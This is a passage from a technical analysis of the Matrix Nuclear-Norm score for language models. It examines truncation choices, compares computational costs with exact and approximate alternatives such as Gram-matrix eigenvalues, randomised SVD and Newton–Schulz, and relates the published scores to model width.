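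One could instead truncate the nuclear norm itself by adding only the D largest singular values. This sum is the Ky Fan norm of order D. It equals the spectral norm when D = 1 and the nuclear norm when D is at least the rank.

Dropping a singular value discards a direction that no weighted sum of the remaining directions can reproduce, whereas dropping a column discards a hidden dimension that may only duplicate one that remains. In matrix P of the previous section, the four tokens lie along one line and all four columns are identical. Removing three of the columns loses no information about the tokens but cuts the column-norm sum from 4 to 1.

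The table shows both kinds of truncation for P and for Q, whose four tokens spread equally over two directions.

| D | P, column lengths | Q, column lengths | P, singular values | Q, singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 2.83 |

By column lengths, Q scores higher at D = 1 and 2, and P scores higher at D = 3 and 4. Q is the more diverse matrix, so a small D ranks them correctly here, but only because of the choice of axes. After the rotation in the previous section, which leaves a model's predictions unchanged, P scores higher at D = 1, the two tie at D = 2, and Q scores higher at D = 3 and 4. No value of D ranks them correctly in both cases.

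The Ky Fan norm doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but it also ranks P first at D = 1. Row scaling fixes the sum of the squared singular values, so a larger top singular value means the tokens are more concentrated. A low-order Ky Fan norm of a normalised matrix therefore tends to rise as diversity falls.

Truncation also removes the column-norm sum's only guarantee, which is that it is never below the nuclear norm. For P, whose nuclear norm is 2, the truncated sum is below 2 at D = 1 and above 2 at D = 3.

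The "truncated nuclear norm" used in matrix completion is different: it leaves out the *largest* singular values and adds up the rest. *Truncated Nuclear Norm Minimization for Image Restoration Based On Iterative Support Detection* (Wang and Su, 2014) uses it to restore images. Minimising it pushes the weak directions towards zero without shrinking the strong ones, which are supposed to contain the picture. The Ky Fan norm and the truncated norm add up to the nuclear norm if both split the list of singular values at the same place.

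### Which D the published scores used

In their theory, Li and colleagues set D to the smaller of L and d. This leaves nothing out of the sum for the classifiers that the formula came from, because a matrix with B rows and C columns has at most min(B, C) nonzero columns when every row gives one class a probability of 1.

Hidden states usually have nonzero values in every column. For a 500-token text in a model with 4,096 hidden dimensions, D = 500 keeps every nonzero singular value, because there are at most 499, but it drops 3,596 columns, which hold 88% of the variance if all the columns are equally long. In the earlier example of 500 tokens pointing in random directions, the true nuclear norm is 490, and truncation changes the estimate from 1,430, a large overestimate, to 185, a large underestimate.

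Li and colleagues do not state the value of D used in their experiments, but they write that their code specifies all the hyperparameters. The code's README file defines a function that sets D to the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions unless the user passes another value. The README's example passes no D. Its sentence has about ten tokens and its model has 2,048 hidden dimensions, so the function keeps about ten of the 2,048 columns. The README lists the scripts for the published experiments without their contents, so it does not show whether the published scores used this default.

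The reported scores also give some evidence about the value of D. By the earlier bound on column lengths, the score is at most √(D/L), so D must be at least L times the squared score. Li and colleagues report a score of 0.7883 at a length of 512 tokens for the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, which has 111 million parameters. D must therefore be at least 319, which rules out a small constant such as 10 or 100 and is consistent with the default of 512.

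However, they report 0.9132 for the same model at 1,024 tokens. That would require a D of at least 854, but the model has only 768 hidden dimensions. Perhaps many of the texts were shorter than 1,024 tokens, or the experiments did not follow the published formula. The default is the most likely setting, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

If the default was used, the share of columns that the score leaves out depends on the text's length and the model's width. For the same text, the score leaves out a larger share in a wider model, which makes models of different sizes harder to compare.

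### What a slowly decaying spectrum loses

Suppose a long text's vectors spread over 1,000 directions, with the variance along the i-th direction proportional to 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.49, and its first 100 terms add up to about 5.19, so the top 100 directions account for 5.19/7.49, or about 69%, of the variance.

The i-th singular value is proportional to 1/√i. The first 100 terms add up to about 18.6 and all 1,000 to about 61.8, so the top 100 directions contribute 30% of the nuclear norm. They contribute about 54% of the matrix entropy. Treating the other 900 directions as noise would remove less than a third of the variance but most of the nuclear norm. The soft count N²/L, where N is the nuclear norm, would fall from about 510 to 46.

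Truncation can also reverse a comparison. A second text of the same length, with equal variance in all 1,000 directions, would be more diverse than the first by every graded measure, and its nuclear norm would be 40% higher. But its top 100 singular values would add up to less than half as much as the first text's. The Ky Fan norm would rank the two texts in the wrong order at every D below about 500.

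If we keep the longest columns instead of the strongest directions, the loss also depends on how the variance is divided among the hidden dimensions. No D hidden dimensions can hold more variance than the D strongest directions. The 100 strongest directions hold 69% of the first text's variance, so the 100 longest columns could hold at most 69%. They would hold only 2.4% if the variance were spread evenly over all 4,096 hidden dimensions.

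### The case for truncation

Truncation makes the nuclear norm less sensitive to noise in weak directions. In the earlier example of faint noise spread over 498 directions, N²/L rose from 1 to about 1.5. If we keep the ten largest singular values, the square of their sum divided by L rises only to about 1.008.

Truncation also tightens the bound on the error caused by noise. Noise changes the Ky Fan norm by at most √D times the Frobenius norm of the noise. In the earlier example of a 500-token matrix with 1% noise, the sum of the ten largest singular values can change by only about 0.7, which is at worst 7% of its value. The corresponding bound for the full nuclear norm is 22%.

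Both arguments are about singular values, not columns. Dropping columns filters out noise only if the noise is confined to separate hidden dimensions. Noise that affects every dimension also increases the norms of the columns that remain.

In some experiments, a few strong directions contain everything of interest. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) studies models trained on sequences with known underlying factors. The top 12 singular vectors of the activations were strongly related to these factors and all the later ones were unrelated, so truncating after the 12th would lose nothing relevant. But someone who builds a task from a few factors knows in advance how much structure to look for, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

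### Whether weak directions carry information

The most direct test is to remove the low-variance directions from a working model and see whether its predictions get worse. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) did this with GPT-2 by projecting the hidden states in blocks 3 to 8 onto their directions of highest variance. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

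| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| all 768 | 100% | 47 |

The weakest 512 directions hold about 0.1% of the variance, but removing them triples the perplexity, so they can't be only noise. But the percentages probably exaggerate the contrast, because two directions held 90% of the variance after block 3. This looks like the effect of massive activations, and row scaling would reduce the two directions' share. The test also covers middle layers, where later blocks can amplify a weak signal, while the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score uses the last hidden states.

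Salfati's other evidence is less convincing. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance and the 128 that best predict the final block's output overlapped by only 4%. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on a common definition, so this shows that variance is a poor guide to prediction, but not that the predictive directions have especially low variance. Salfati also found that GPT-2 is about equally sensitive to small disturbances in every direction, and defines a direction's importance as its variance times this sensitivity. If sensitivity is uniform, importance by this definition is exactly as concentrated as variance, so the finding does not support Salfati's conclusion that importance is spread broadly.

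The last hidden states affect the predictions only through the output layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that even a large change barely affects the predictions if it is in a direction that the output layer is nearly insensitive to. By the same reasoning, a small change matters if the output layer amplifies it enough. The singular values of the hidden states don't measure how the output layer scales each direction, so they can't show which case applies.

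For two sets of prompts, the same paper reports angles of about 84 and 86 degrees between the direction of the model's prediction and the main axes of variance. This is weak evidence, since almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A more useful result is that ordering directions by variance recovered on average 80% of the geometric pattern under study for one set of prompts, but only 46% for the most varied set. A cut-off by variance may therefore lose more on varied text.

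A direction can be useful even if it holds little of the variance. One example is a "truth direction", which researchers find by training a simple classifier to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the truth direction held about 1% of the variance or less on five of nine tasks, and up to 29% on the others. In the 1/i spectrum above, the direction with about 1% of the variance ranks 13th, so a cut-off at 100 would keep it. These results are evidence against a very small D, but not against truncation in general.

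There was a similar dispute over the small singular values of weight matrices. Some researchers had found them essential, while others had improved models by removing them. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared each matrix's singular values with the range that random entries would produce. Some of the learned values lay below that range, so a small singular value can be a sign of learning. In the feed-forward blocks of Pythia, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values harmed the model more than removing a tenth from the middle.

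Much of the disagreement came from differences in when the smallest singular values were removed. When Staats and colleagues removed them from the weight matrices of BERT, an older language model, and then fine-tuned it to answer yes-or-no questions, its accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned first and removed the values afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. The same part of a spectrum can therefore be dispensable at one stage of training and essential at another. This result doesn't carry over directly to hidden states, because a weight matrix's singular values describe how it transforms its input, not how a text's vectors spread out.

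*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, similarly notes that much of the information of interest depends on context and that variance alone can't capture it. In benchmarks the survey cites, principal component analysis, the standard method for ranking directions by variance, did worse than most alternatives at detecting concepts and at steering models.

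### Why a fixed cut-off treats models unequally

In their work on compressing stored key and value vectors, Chen and colleagues considered keeping a fixed number k of the strongest directions in every layer and measuring the resulting error. They rejected this for two reasons that apply equally to D: nothing indicates which k to choose, and the result ignores the rest of the spectrum. Instead, they divided Roy and Vetterli's effective rank by the true rank, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that depends on every singular value.

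Their experiments show why one k does not suit every model. On a set of instructions, the average ratio for the key vectors was 0.023 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.428 in Qwen3-4B. Heavy truncation of the keys and values raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity only modestly but substantially harmed Qwen3-4B. Across datasets, the ratio in Qwen3-4B also correlated with the harm from truncation, at 0.88 for values and 0.64 for keys.

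Truncation did less harm to languages with little training data, such as Arabic and Finnish, which had low ratios, than to English instructions, which had higher ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model uses fewer directions for material it has learned poorly. If the same is true of hidden states, a small fixed D would discard the most from the material the model has learned best.

### Vo's combined score

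Within weeks of the score's first appearance, Vo (2024) noted in *Combining Entropy and Matrix Nuclear Norm for Enhanced Evaluation* that the score "may incur information loss depending on the selected top dimension". Vo's remedy is to add matrix entropy as a second measure. The combined score compares two models using a weighted sum of the difference in their matrix entropies and the difference in their nuclear norms, with weights that the user chooses.

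As the text defines it, the second term of the combined score is always zero. Vo computes the nuclear norm from the covariance matrix of the normalised hidden states, HᵀH/n, where H has n rows of length one. The singular values of this matrix are the variance shares λᵢ, which add up to 1 for every model and every text. So the nuclear norm is the same for any two models, and the combined score is only a weighted difference in entropy.

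Vo also proposes saving time with a truncated singular value decomposition, which computes only the largest singular values. The nuclear-norm term would then no longer be constant but would equal the share of variance in the directions kept, which is lower when the variance is more spread out. In the example with 1,000 directions, keeping the top 100 gives 0.69 for the decaying spectrum and 0.10 for the even one. Vo interprets a larger value as a richer representation, which is backwards.

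The paper's full algorithm differs from its text by applying the nuclear norm to the hidden states themselves and replacing entropy with effective rank. It does not define the nuclear-norm function. If the function returns the exact nuclear norm, Q scores higher than P by 1 in effective rank and by 0.83 in nuclear norm, so the combined score correctly favours Q. If it is the column-length function of Li and colleagues with the default D, Q still scores 1 higher in effective rank but 1.17 lower in column lengths, so the combined score favours P when the two are weighted equally.

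Vo describes extensive experiments on Llama-3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a test of how much each of the two terms contributes, but the paper gives no numbers from either. Its "Experimental Results" section contains only one sentence introducing the results.

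## The cost of computing the score and the alternatives

The main attraction of the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score is speed. In tests on the Cerebras-GPT models, Li and colleagues found it 8.6 to 24.3 times faster to compute than matrix entropy. But their complexity analysis assumes a slow method of computing entropy. When a text has fewer tokens than the model has hidden dimensions, another calculation gives the same entropy with far fewer operations, and it also gives the exact nuclear norm.

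### Counting the operations

Let Z be the normalised hidden-state matrix, with L rows and d columns. In the analysis of Li and colleagues, computing matrix entropy takes three steps:

1. Centre the matrix and scale its rows, which takes on the order of Ld operations.
2. Form the d by d covariance matrix from ZᵀZ. Each of its d² entries is a sum of L products, so this takes about Ld² multiplications.
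3. Decompose the covariance matrix to find its eigenvalues, which takes on the order of d³ operations.

The Matrix Nuclear-Norm score starts with the same step, then takes about Ld multiplications to compute the column lengths and on the order of d log d comparisons to sort them.

For a text of 128 tokens in a model with 5,120 hidden dimensions, computing the covariance matrix takes about 3.4 billion multiplications and decomposing it takes about 134 billion, ignoring constant factors. Computing the column lengths takes about 0.7 million.

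Li and colleagues summarise this as a reduction from O(n³) to O(n²), which assumes that L and d are about equal. They write that the amount of computation "might differ slightly" when they are not, but the difference is large here because d (5,120) is 40 times L (128). For texts of fixed length, the computation needed for the score grows only in proportion to d, which is better than they claim.

The same rounding makes the exact nuclear norm appear to need far more computation than it does. Li and colleagues first correctly give the number of operations as the smaller of L²d and Ld². They then replace both dimensions with the larger one, which turns 84 million operations into 134 billion for the 128-token text. Cui and colleagues started from the same formula in 2020 but concluded that the exact nuclear norm adds an "almost negligible" amount of computation to training because batches are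 small.

### The published timings

The table gives a selection of the running times that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Matrix entropy (seconds) | Matrix Nuclear-Norm (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT 111M | 623.5 | 72.7 | 8.6 |
| Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | 6,760 | 379 | 17.8 |
| Cerebras-GPT 6.7B | 38,791 | 1,598 | 24.3 |
| Cerebras-GPT 13B | 59,028 | 2,984 | 19.8 |
| Pythia 14M | 52.9 | 22.3 | 2.4 |
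| Pythia 410M | 1,041 | 81 | 12.8 |
| Pythia 1B | 4,650 | 114 | 40.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6,387 | 348 | 18.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 47,274 | 1,276 | 37.0 |

For the largest Cerebras-GPT model, the score cut the time from more than 16 hours to about 50 minutes. The advantage tends to grow with model size, but not steadily. The highest ratio, 40.8, is for Pythia 1B. Pythia 1B and Pythia 1.4B both have 2,048 hidden dimensions, so computing the score from their hidden states takes the same work for the same text, yet the 1.4B run took three times as long. Li and colleagues report one time per model and no measure of variation, so the individual ratios are not very reliable.

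From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest, the time for matrix entropy rises 95-fold while the number of parameters rises 117-fold. This is much slower than exponential growth, although they also write that the time "grows exponentially" with model size.

The running time also grows more slowly than the d³ term predicts. As the number of hidden dimensions, d, rises from 768 to 5,120, d³ grows 296-fold and d² grows 44-fold, while the measured time grows 95-fold. Some steps take time that grows more slowly than d³, and computers usually process large matrices more efficiently than small ones. Still, the increase is far too steep for a method whose running time is proportional to d, which suggests that the tests did decompose the d by d matrix.

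### Whether the timings include running the model

A score based on hidden states requires running the model on the text (a forward pass). Li and colleagues do not state whether their timings include this step, but judging by the numbers, it appears to be included.

The reported times appear to cover more than calculating the column lengths. For the same texts, the time for that calculation should rise about sevenfold between the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, in line with their width, but the reported time rose 41-fold. The times are also too long for that calculation alone. If a run covered 10,000 texts, the size of the Wikipedia samples that Li and colleagues used elsewhere, the 2,984 seconds for the 13B model would be about 0.3 seconds per text. For a 500-token text, the column lengths take about 2.6 million multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can finish in well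 under a millisecond. A forward pass takes roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about 6.5 trillion for that text.

The example code from Li and colleagues also runs the model and computes the score in a single block, but this is weaker evidence because the timings came from separate scripts.

If the timings for the score are mostly forward passes, the published ratios compare total running times and understate how much faster it is to compute column lengths than a d by d decomposition. In that case, computing the score faster would save almost no time overall. An exact method can be slower than column lengths as long as it takes little time compared with the forward pass, which everyone who uses hidden states must run anyway. Li and colleagues list the resources needed for extremely large models as a remaining limitation.

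### Exact values from token similarities

The exact method that needs less computation replaces the d × d matrix ZᵀZ with the L × L matrix ZZᵀ. Each entry of ZZᵀ is the dot product of two rows of Z, which have length one, so it equals the cosine of the angle between two tokens' centred vectors.

The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of ZᵀZ with a non-zero eigenvalue μ, so that

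ZᵀZv = μv.

Multiplying both sides by Z gives

ZZᵀ(Zv) = μ(Zv).

The vector Zv can't be zero, because then ZᵀZv would be zero too. So Zv is an eigenvector of ZZᵀ with the same eigenvalue μ. Swapping Z and Zᵀ proves the converse.

The non-zero eigenvalues of ZZᵀ are the squares of the non-zero singular values of Z, so we can use them to compute matrix entropy, every other effective number and the nuclear norm exactly.

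Forming ZZᵀ takes about L²d multiplications, and decomposing it takes on the order of L³. For the text of 128 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, these steps take about 84 million and 2 million multiplications, and their total is about 1,600 times smaller than the 138 billion for the covariance method. The example code by Li and colleagues uses a ten-token sentence and a model with 2,048 dimensions, so forming ZZᵀ takes about 200,000 multiplications, while d³ is 8.6 billion.

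A forward pass of a 13B model on 128 tokens takes about 1.7 trillion multiplications, about 20,000 times as many as the exact calculation from ZZᵀ. The covariance method needs only about 8% as many operations as the forward pass by the same count, although it seems to have taken far longer in the timings. A decomposition needs several times d³ operations, and many of them must run one after another, which is slow on graphics processors. Operation counts therefore understate the time decompositions take, which is a good reason to decompose the smaller matrix.

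Scaling the published figures gives a rough estimate of the time. Matrix entropy added about 56,000 seconds to the run on the 13B model. If every text had 128 tokens and time were proportional to the operation count, the smaller matrix would reduce this to about 35 seconds. The real time would be higher because hardware processes small matrices less efficiently, but even 350 seconds would add only about 12% to the 2,984 seconds that the score took.

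Other researchers already use the smaller matrix. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) defines matrix entropy directly from ZZᵀ and applies it to the tokens of a single prompt, following Wei and colleagues. Code for both methods appeared the year before the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score, in the supplement to *VNE* (2023), a paper on training image models. One version decomposes the covariance matrix, and the other takes the singular values of the normalised matrix directly. A comment in the code describes the second as "equivalent and faster when N < d", where N is the number of rows.

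The same supplement reports that computing exact entropy accounted for 1.4% to 4.4% of total training time, averaging 2.68%, for two image models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, trained on batches of 64 to 256 images. These batches have about as many rows as a short text has tokens, although the models are not language models.

Wei and colleagues defined their measure with the covariance matrix because its size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. The measure can also be computed from the Gram matrix of the tokens, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Evaluating a 1.3B model on the dolly-15k dataset took them about an hour on one NVIDIA A800 GPU, although their measure needs the entropy of both a trained and an untrained model. Li and colleagues report almost two hours for matrix entropy with a 1.3B model, but they don't say what hardware they used.

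Computing singular values from the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ makes the small ones less accurate, because the eigenvalues are squared singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, round-off errors are around 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue, so singular values below about 0.03% of the largest become unreliable. These errors barely affect matrix entropy, but hundreds of them could add up in the nuclear norm. Using 64-bit numbers or computing the singular values of Z directly largely solves the problem.

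### Long texts and pooled texts

The advantage of using ZZᵀ shrinks as the text gets longer and disappears when L reaches d. With 5,120 hidden dimensions and 1,024 tokens, the ZZᵀ method still takes about 25 times fewer operations than the covariance method. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model has only 768 dimensions, so for a text of 1,024 tokens the covariance matrix is smaller. The covariance method then takes about 1.1 billion operations in total, compared with 1.9 billion for the ZZᵀ method. The best exact method is always to decompose whichever matrix is smaller.

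Using column lengths saves the most computation when L and d are both large and nearly equal. For a text of 5,120 tokens in a model with 5,120 dimensions, either exact method takes about 268 billion operations, compared with 26 million for the column lengths. The forward pass of a 13B model would take about 67 trillion, or about 250 times as many as either exact method. The difference in time would be much smaller, however, because decompositions run more slowly per operation.

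If we pool 10,000 texts of 200 tokens each into one matrix, it has 2 million rows, and its table of token similarities would have 4 trillion entries. The covariance matrix is d by d however many tokens there are. We can build it by adding up the contributions of one text at a time, and then decompose it once instead of 10,000 times. For d = 5,120, each token adds about 26 million multiplications, or 0.2% of the computation needed to run a 13B model on it.

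Pooling also changes what the entropy measures, from the spread of tokens within a typical text to the spread of tokens across the whole dataset. Skean and colleagues measure the two separately. Their "prompt entropy" uses the tokens of one prompt, while their "dataset entropy" averages each prompt's token vectors into one vector and measures the spread of those averages. When there are more prompts than hidden dimensions, the dataset entropy requires less computation if it is calculated from the covariance matrix.

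A simpler way to save time is to use fewer texts. Wei and colleagues measured the fall in effective rank between untrained and trained versions of OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, on samples of Wikipedia. The fall was 136.20 with 10,000 texts, 132.39 with 5,000 and 136.14 with 1,000. Using a tenth of the texts would reduce the computation for the forward passes by about 90%, a saving that changing the formula can't provide. Results may be less stable for other models or for the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score.

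### The participation ratio needs no decomposition

The participation ratio, the effective number of order 2, can be computed exactly without finding any eigenvalues. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, prove this for the matrix of dot products between a response's hidden states. They use the resulting entropy to help detect wrong answers.

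For a symmetric matrix, the squared entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of ZZᵀ add up to L, so

participation ratio = L² / (sum of the squared entries of ZZᵀ).

The participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine over all ordered pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. If all the tokens lie along one line, every squared cosine is 1, so the participation ratio is also 1.

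The formula correctly ranks Q above P, the two four-token matrices from earlier sections, whereas the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score ranks P higher. In P, all 16 cosines are 1 or −1, so the participation ratio is 16/16 = 1. In Q, eight cosines are 1 or −1 and the other eight are 0, so the ratio is 16/8 = 2.

By Medina and colleagues' operation counts, avoiding the decomposition saves little when d is much larger than the number of tokens, although they give this difference in size as the reason the saving is substantial. When d is large, most of the operations go into forming the matrix, which both methods have to do. For 128 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, skipping the decomposition saves only about 2% of the operations. The saving in time could be larger because matrix multiplication suits graphics processors better. Skipping the decomposition also removes the risk that it will fail to converge.

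Their formula also uses the hidden states without centring them or scaling the rows, so the shared offset and a few very long rows can dominate the result.

The participation ratio also gives a lower limit for the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm N satisfies

√(L × participation ratio) ≤ N ≤ column-norm sum,

provided the sum includes all the columns. For P the limits are 2 and 4, and the true value is 2. For Q both limits are 2.83. A narrow gap shows that the column lengths are a good approximation for that text, while a wide one means that they may not be. But computing the lower limit takes nearly as many operations as computing the exact nuclear norm of a short text, so this check is mainly useful when a decomposition is too slow.

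### Approximations for large matrices

Approximate methods are worth considering when L and d are both in the thousands. Apart from random error, their results depend only on the singular values and not on the choice of axes, and each method has some guarantee about its accuracy.

**Randomised singular value decomposition** estimates the strongest directions of Z. It multiplies Z by a random matrix with k columns, finds k perpendicular directions that span the result, and projects Z onto them. The projected matrix has at most k non-zero singular values, and none exceeds the corresponding singular value of Z, so their sum never exceeds the nuclear norm of Z. Most of the computation consists of about 2kLd multiplications.

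A standard result shows that, with 201 random columns, the method misses in expectation at most twice as much variance as the best 100 directions would. This bound is useful when the singular values fall quickly, but it is weak for the earlier spectrum of 1,000 directions with variance proportional to 1/i, where even the best 100 directions miss 31% of the variance and 70% of the nuclear norm.

**Stochastic Lanczos estimation** uses random vectors to cover all the directions. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The nuclear norm of Z is the trace of (ZZᵀ)^(1/2). If the entries of a vector v are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected value of vᵀMv is the trace of M, so the nuclear norm is the expected value of vᵀ(ZZᵀ)^(1/2)v. The Lanczos method approximates this quantity for each v by repeatedly multiplying a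 vector by Zᵀ and then by Z, without forming ZZᵀ or its square root. Each step takes about 2Ld multiplications.

With s probes, the standard deviation of the average is at most √(2L/s). For 4,000 tokens and 30 probes, that is about 16, or 1.6% of a nuclear norm of 1,000. The Lanczos approximation adds its own error, which can be large for weak directions because the square root is steep near zero. With 20 steps per probe, the estimate takes about 1,200 × Ld multiplications. Forming ZZᵀ for the 4,000-token text takes 4,000 × Ld, so the saving is modest, a factor of about three. For 128 tokens, the estimate would take about nine times as many operations as the exact calculation.

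**Randomised estimates of Rényi entropy** use the same probes. The entropy of order q depends on the trace of (ZZᵀ/L) raised to the power q. When q is a whole number above 1, repeated multiplication gives each probe's value exactly, so the only error comes from the random choice of probes. For order 2, each probe needs one multiplication by Zᵀ and one by Z. Other orders, including 1/2, also need the Lanczos method or a polynomial approximation. With s probes, the standard deviation of the estimated trace is at most √(2/s) times the trace, or 10% for 200 probes, and is often much smaller.

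**Newton–Schulz iteration** finds the nuclear norm with matrix multiplications alone. It starts with Y = Z/√L and repeatedly replaces Y with

1.5Y − 0.5YYᵀY.

This step leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. Every non-zero singular value of the starting matrix is between 0 and 1, and repeating the step moves it towards 1. The sum of the products of matching entries of Y and Z then approaches the nuclear norm of Z. Since no singular value of Y exceeds 1, the estimate never exceeds the true value.

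For Q, whose nuclear norm is 2.828, the estimate starts at 2 and reaches 2.5, 2.773 and 2.827 after one, two and three steps. Very small singular values take longer to converge, because each step increases them by only about 50%. One that starts at 0.001 needs nearly 20 steps to get close to 1. Each step takes about 2L²d multiplications when L is smaller than d, so 20 steps take far more operations than an exact decomposition of ZZᵀ. The method can still be competitive in speed on hardware that multiplies matrices quickly.

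The table compares the methods for a text of 128 tokens in a model with 5,120 hidden dimensions. The counts leave out the forward pass and the constant factors in decompositions. They assume 50 columns for the randomised decomposition, 30 probes of 20 steps for the Lanczos estimate, 200 probes for order-2 Rényi entropy and 20 Newton–Schulz steps.

| Method | Main cost | Multiplications | Exactness | What it measures |
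|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix | Ld² + d³ | 138 billion | exact | nuclear norm and entropy of any order |
| Eigenvalues of ZZᵀ | L²d + L³ | 86 million | exact | nuclear norm and entropy of any order |
| Matrix Nuclear-Norm score | Ld, plus a sort | 0.7 million | no guarantee once columns are dropped | lengths of the longest columns |
| Participation ratio from ZZᵀ | L²d | 84 million | exact | entropy of order 2 |
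| Randomised singular value decomposition | 2kLd | 66 million | never above the true value | strongest k directions |
| Stochastic Lanczos | 2Ld per step | 786 million | random error, plus Lanczos error | nuclear norm |
| Randomised Rényi entropy, order 2 | 2Ld per probe | 262 million | random error | entropy of order 2 |
| Newton–Schulz iteration | 2L²d per step | 3.4 billion | approaches the true value from below | nuclear norm |

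## What the published scores for language models show

Li and colleagues argue that their fast score ranks language models sensibly because it mostly falls as models get larger, and they interpret a lower score as better compression. But the score also depends on a model's width (its number of hidden dimensions, d). Width alone could account for much of the fall in their tables.

### Scores for models of different sizes

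Most of the experiments use two families of open models. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models that were all trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. Li and colleagues tested ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

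All the models processed the same texts. Four collections supplied ordinary prose: Wikipedia, the web pages in OpenWebText2, the background passages in dolly-15k (a set of instructions written by people), and the preferred replies in hh-rlhf (a set of human judgements about chatbot replies). Three sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA, Winogrande and PIQA, supplied short texts that each combined a question with its correct answer. The score measures how a model represents such a text, regardless of whether the model would have chosen that answer.

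On Wikipedia, the score fell from 0.674 for the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to 0.471 for the largest. The rank correlation between model size and score measures how consistent such a fall is. It is −1 if the score falls at every step up in size, 1 if it rises at every step, and about 0 if there is no trend.

The table gives rank correlations with model size for the seven Cerebras-GPT models, calculated from the published tables. It also includes matrix entropy and the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token. Li and colleagues took the figures for both from *Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Entropy* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced matrix entropy as a measure for language models.

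| Texts | Matrix Nuclear-Norm score | Matrix entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wikipedia | −0.96 | −1 | −0.96 |
| hh-rlhf | −0.93 | −1 | −1 |
| dolly-15k | −0.75 | −1 | −0.96 |
| PIQA | −0.64 | −1 | −0.96 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.11 | −1 | −1 |
| Winogrande | +0.11 | −1 | −0.96 |

The score follows model size well on three of the prose collections but not at all on two of the question sets, OpenBookQA and Winogrande. On Winogrande, the smallest model gets a better (lower) score than the largest, 0.480 against 0.496, although it answers 48.8% of the questions correctly and the largest answers 64.6%. Li and colleagues describe an "overall downward trend" on the question sets, with anomalies at 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, but with seven models, two anomalies are enough to remove the trend on OpenBookQA and Winogrande.

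The loss does better on every set except OpenWebText2 and Wikipedia, where the two tie. It also takes almost no extra computation, because computing the score already requires a forward pass. If the aim is only to confirm that a larger model is better, the loss is more reliable.

Some of the published numbers look like copying errors. On dolly-15k, the Matrix Nuclear-Norm score and the matrix entropy are both 0.4859 for the 13-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model and both 0.5760 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The tables contain 89 pairs of score and entropy, and two exact matches to four decimal places are unlikely to be chance. In the Cerebras-GPT pair, the score is more likely to be wrong, because it is far above the next smaller model's 0.3904, while the entropies fall smoothly. Without that model, the correlation on dolly-15k improves from −0.75 to −0.94.

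### The Pythia models that did not fit

Li and colleagues excluded three of the ten Pythia models, those with 14 million, 31 million and 1 billion parameters, because their scores deviated from the trend. On OpenWebText2, the rank correlation between score and size is −0.96 for the remaining seven models but only −0.25 for all ten. On Wikipedia, it is −1 for the seven and −0.83 for all ten.

The deviations show a clear pattern when we list the models' widths. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) gives the widths of the two smallest models, and Biderman and colleagues give the rest.

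| Pythia model | Width | dolly-15k | Wikipedia | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 128 | 0.751 | 0.605 | 0.504 |
| 31M | 256 | 0.774 | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| 70M | 512 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| 160M | 768 | 0.610 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| 410M | 1,024 | 0.576 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 0.471 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 0.492 | 0.579 | 0.638 |
| 2.8B | 2,560 | 0.459 | 0.541 | 0.597 |
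| 6.9B | 4,096 | 0.420 | 0.485 | 0.528 |
| 12B | 5,120 | 0.418 | 0.477 | 0.511 |

In each collection, the score rises with model width to a peak and then falls. The peak is at a width of 256 on dolly-15k, 512 on Wikipedia and 768 on OpenWebText2. On OpenWebText2, the 14-million-parameter model has the lowest score, which would make it the best compressor in the family, but it also has by far the highest loss.

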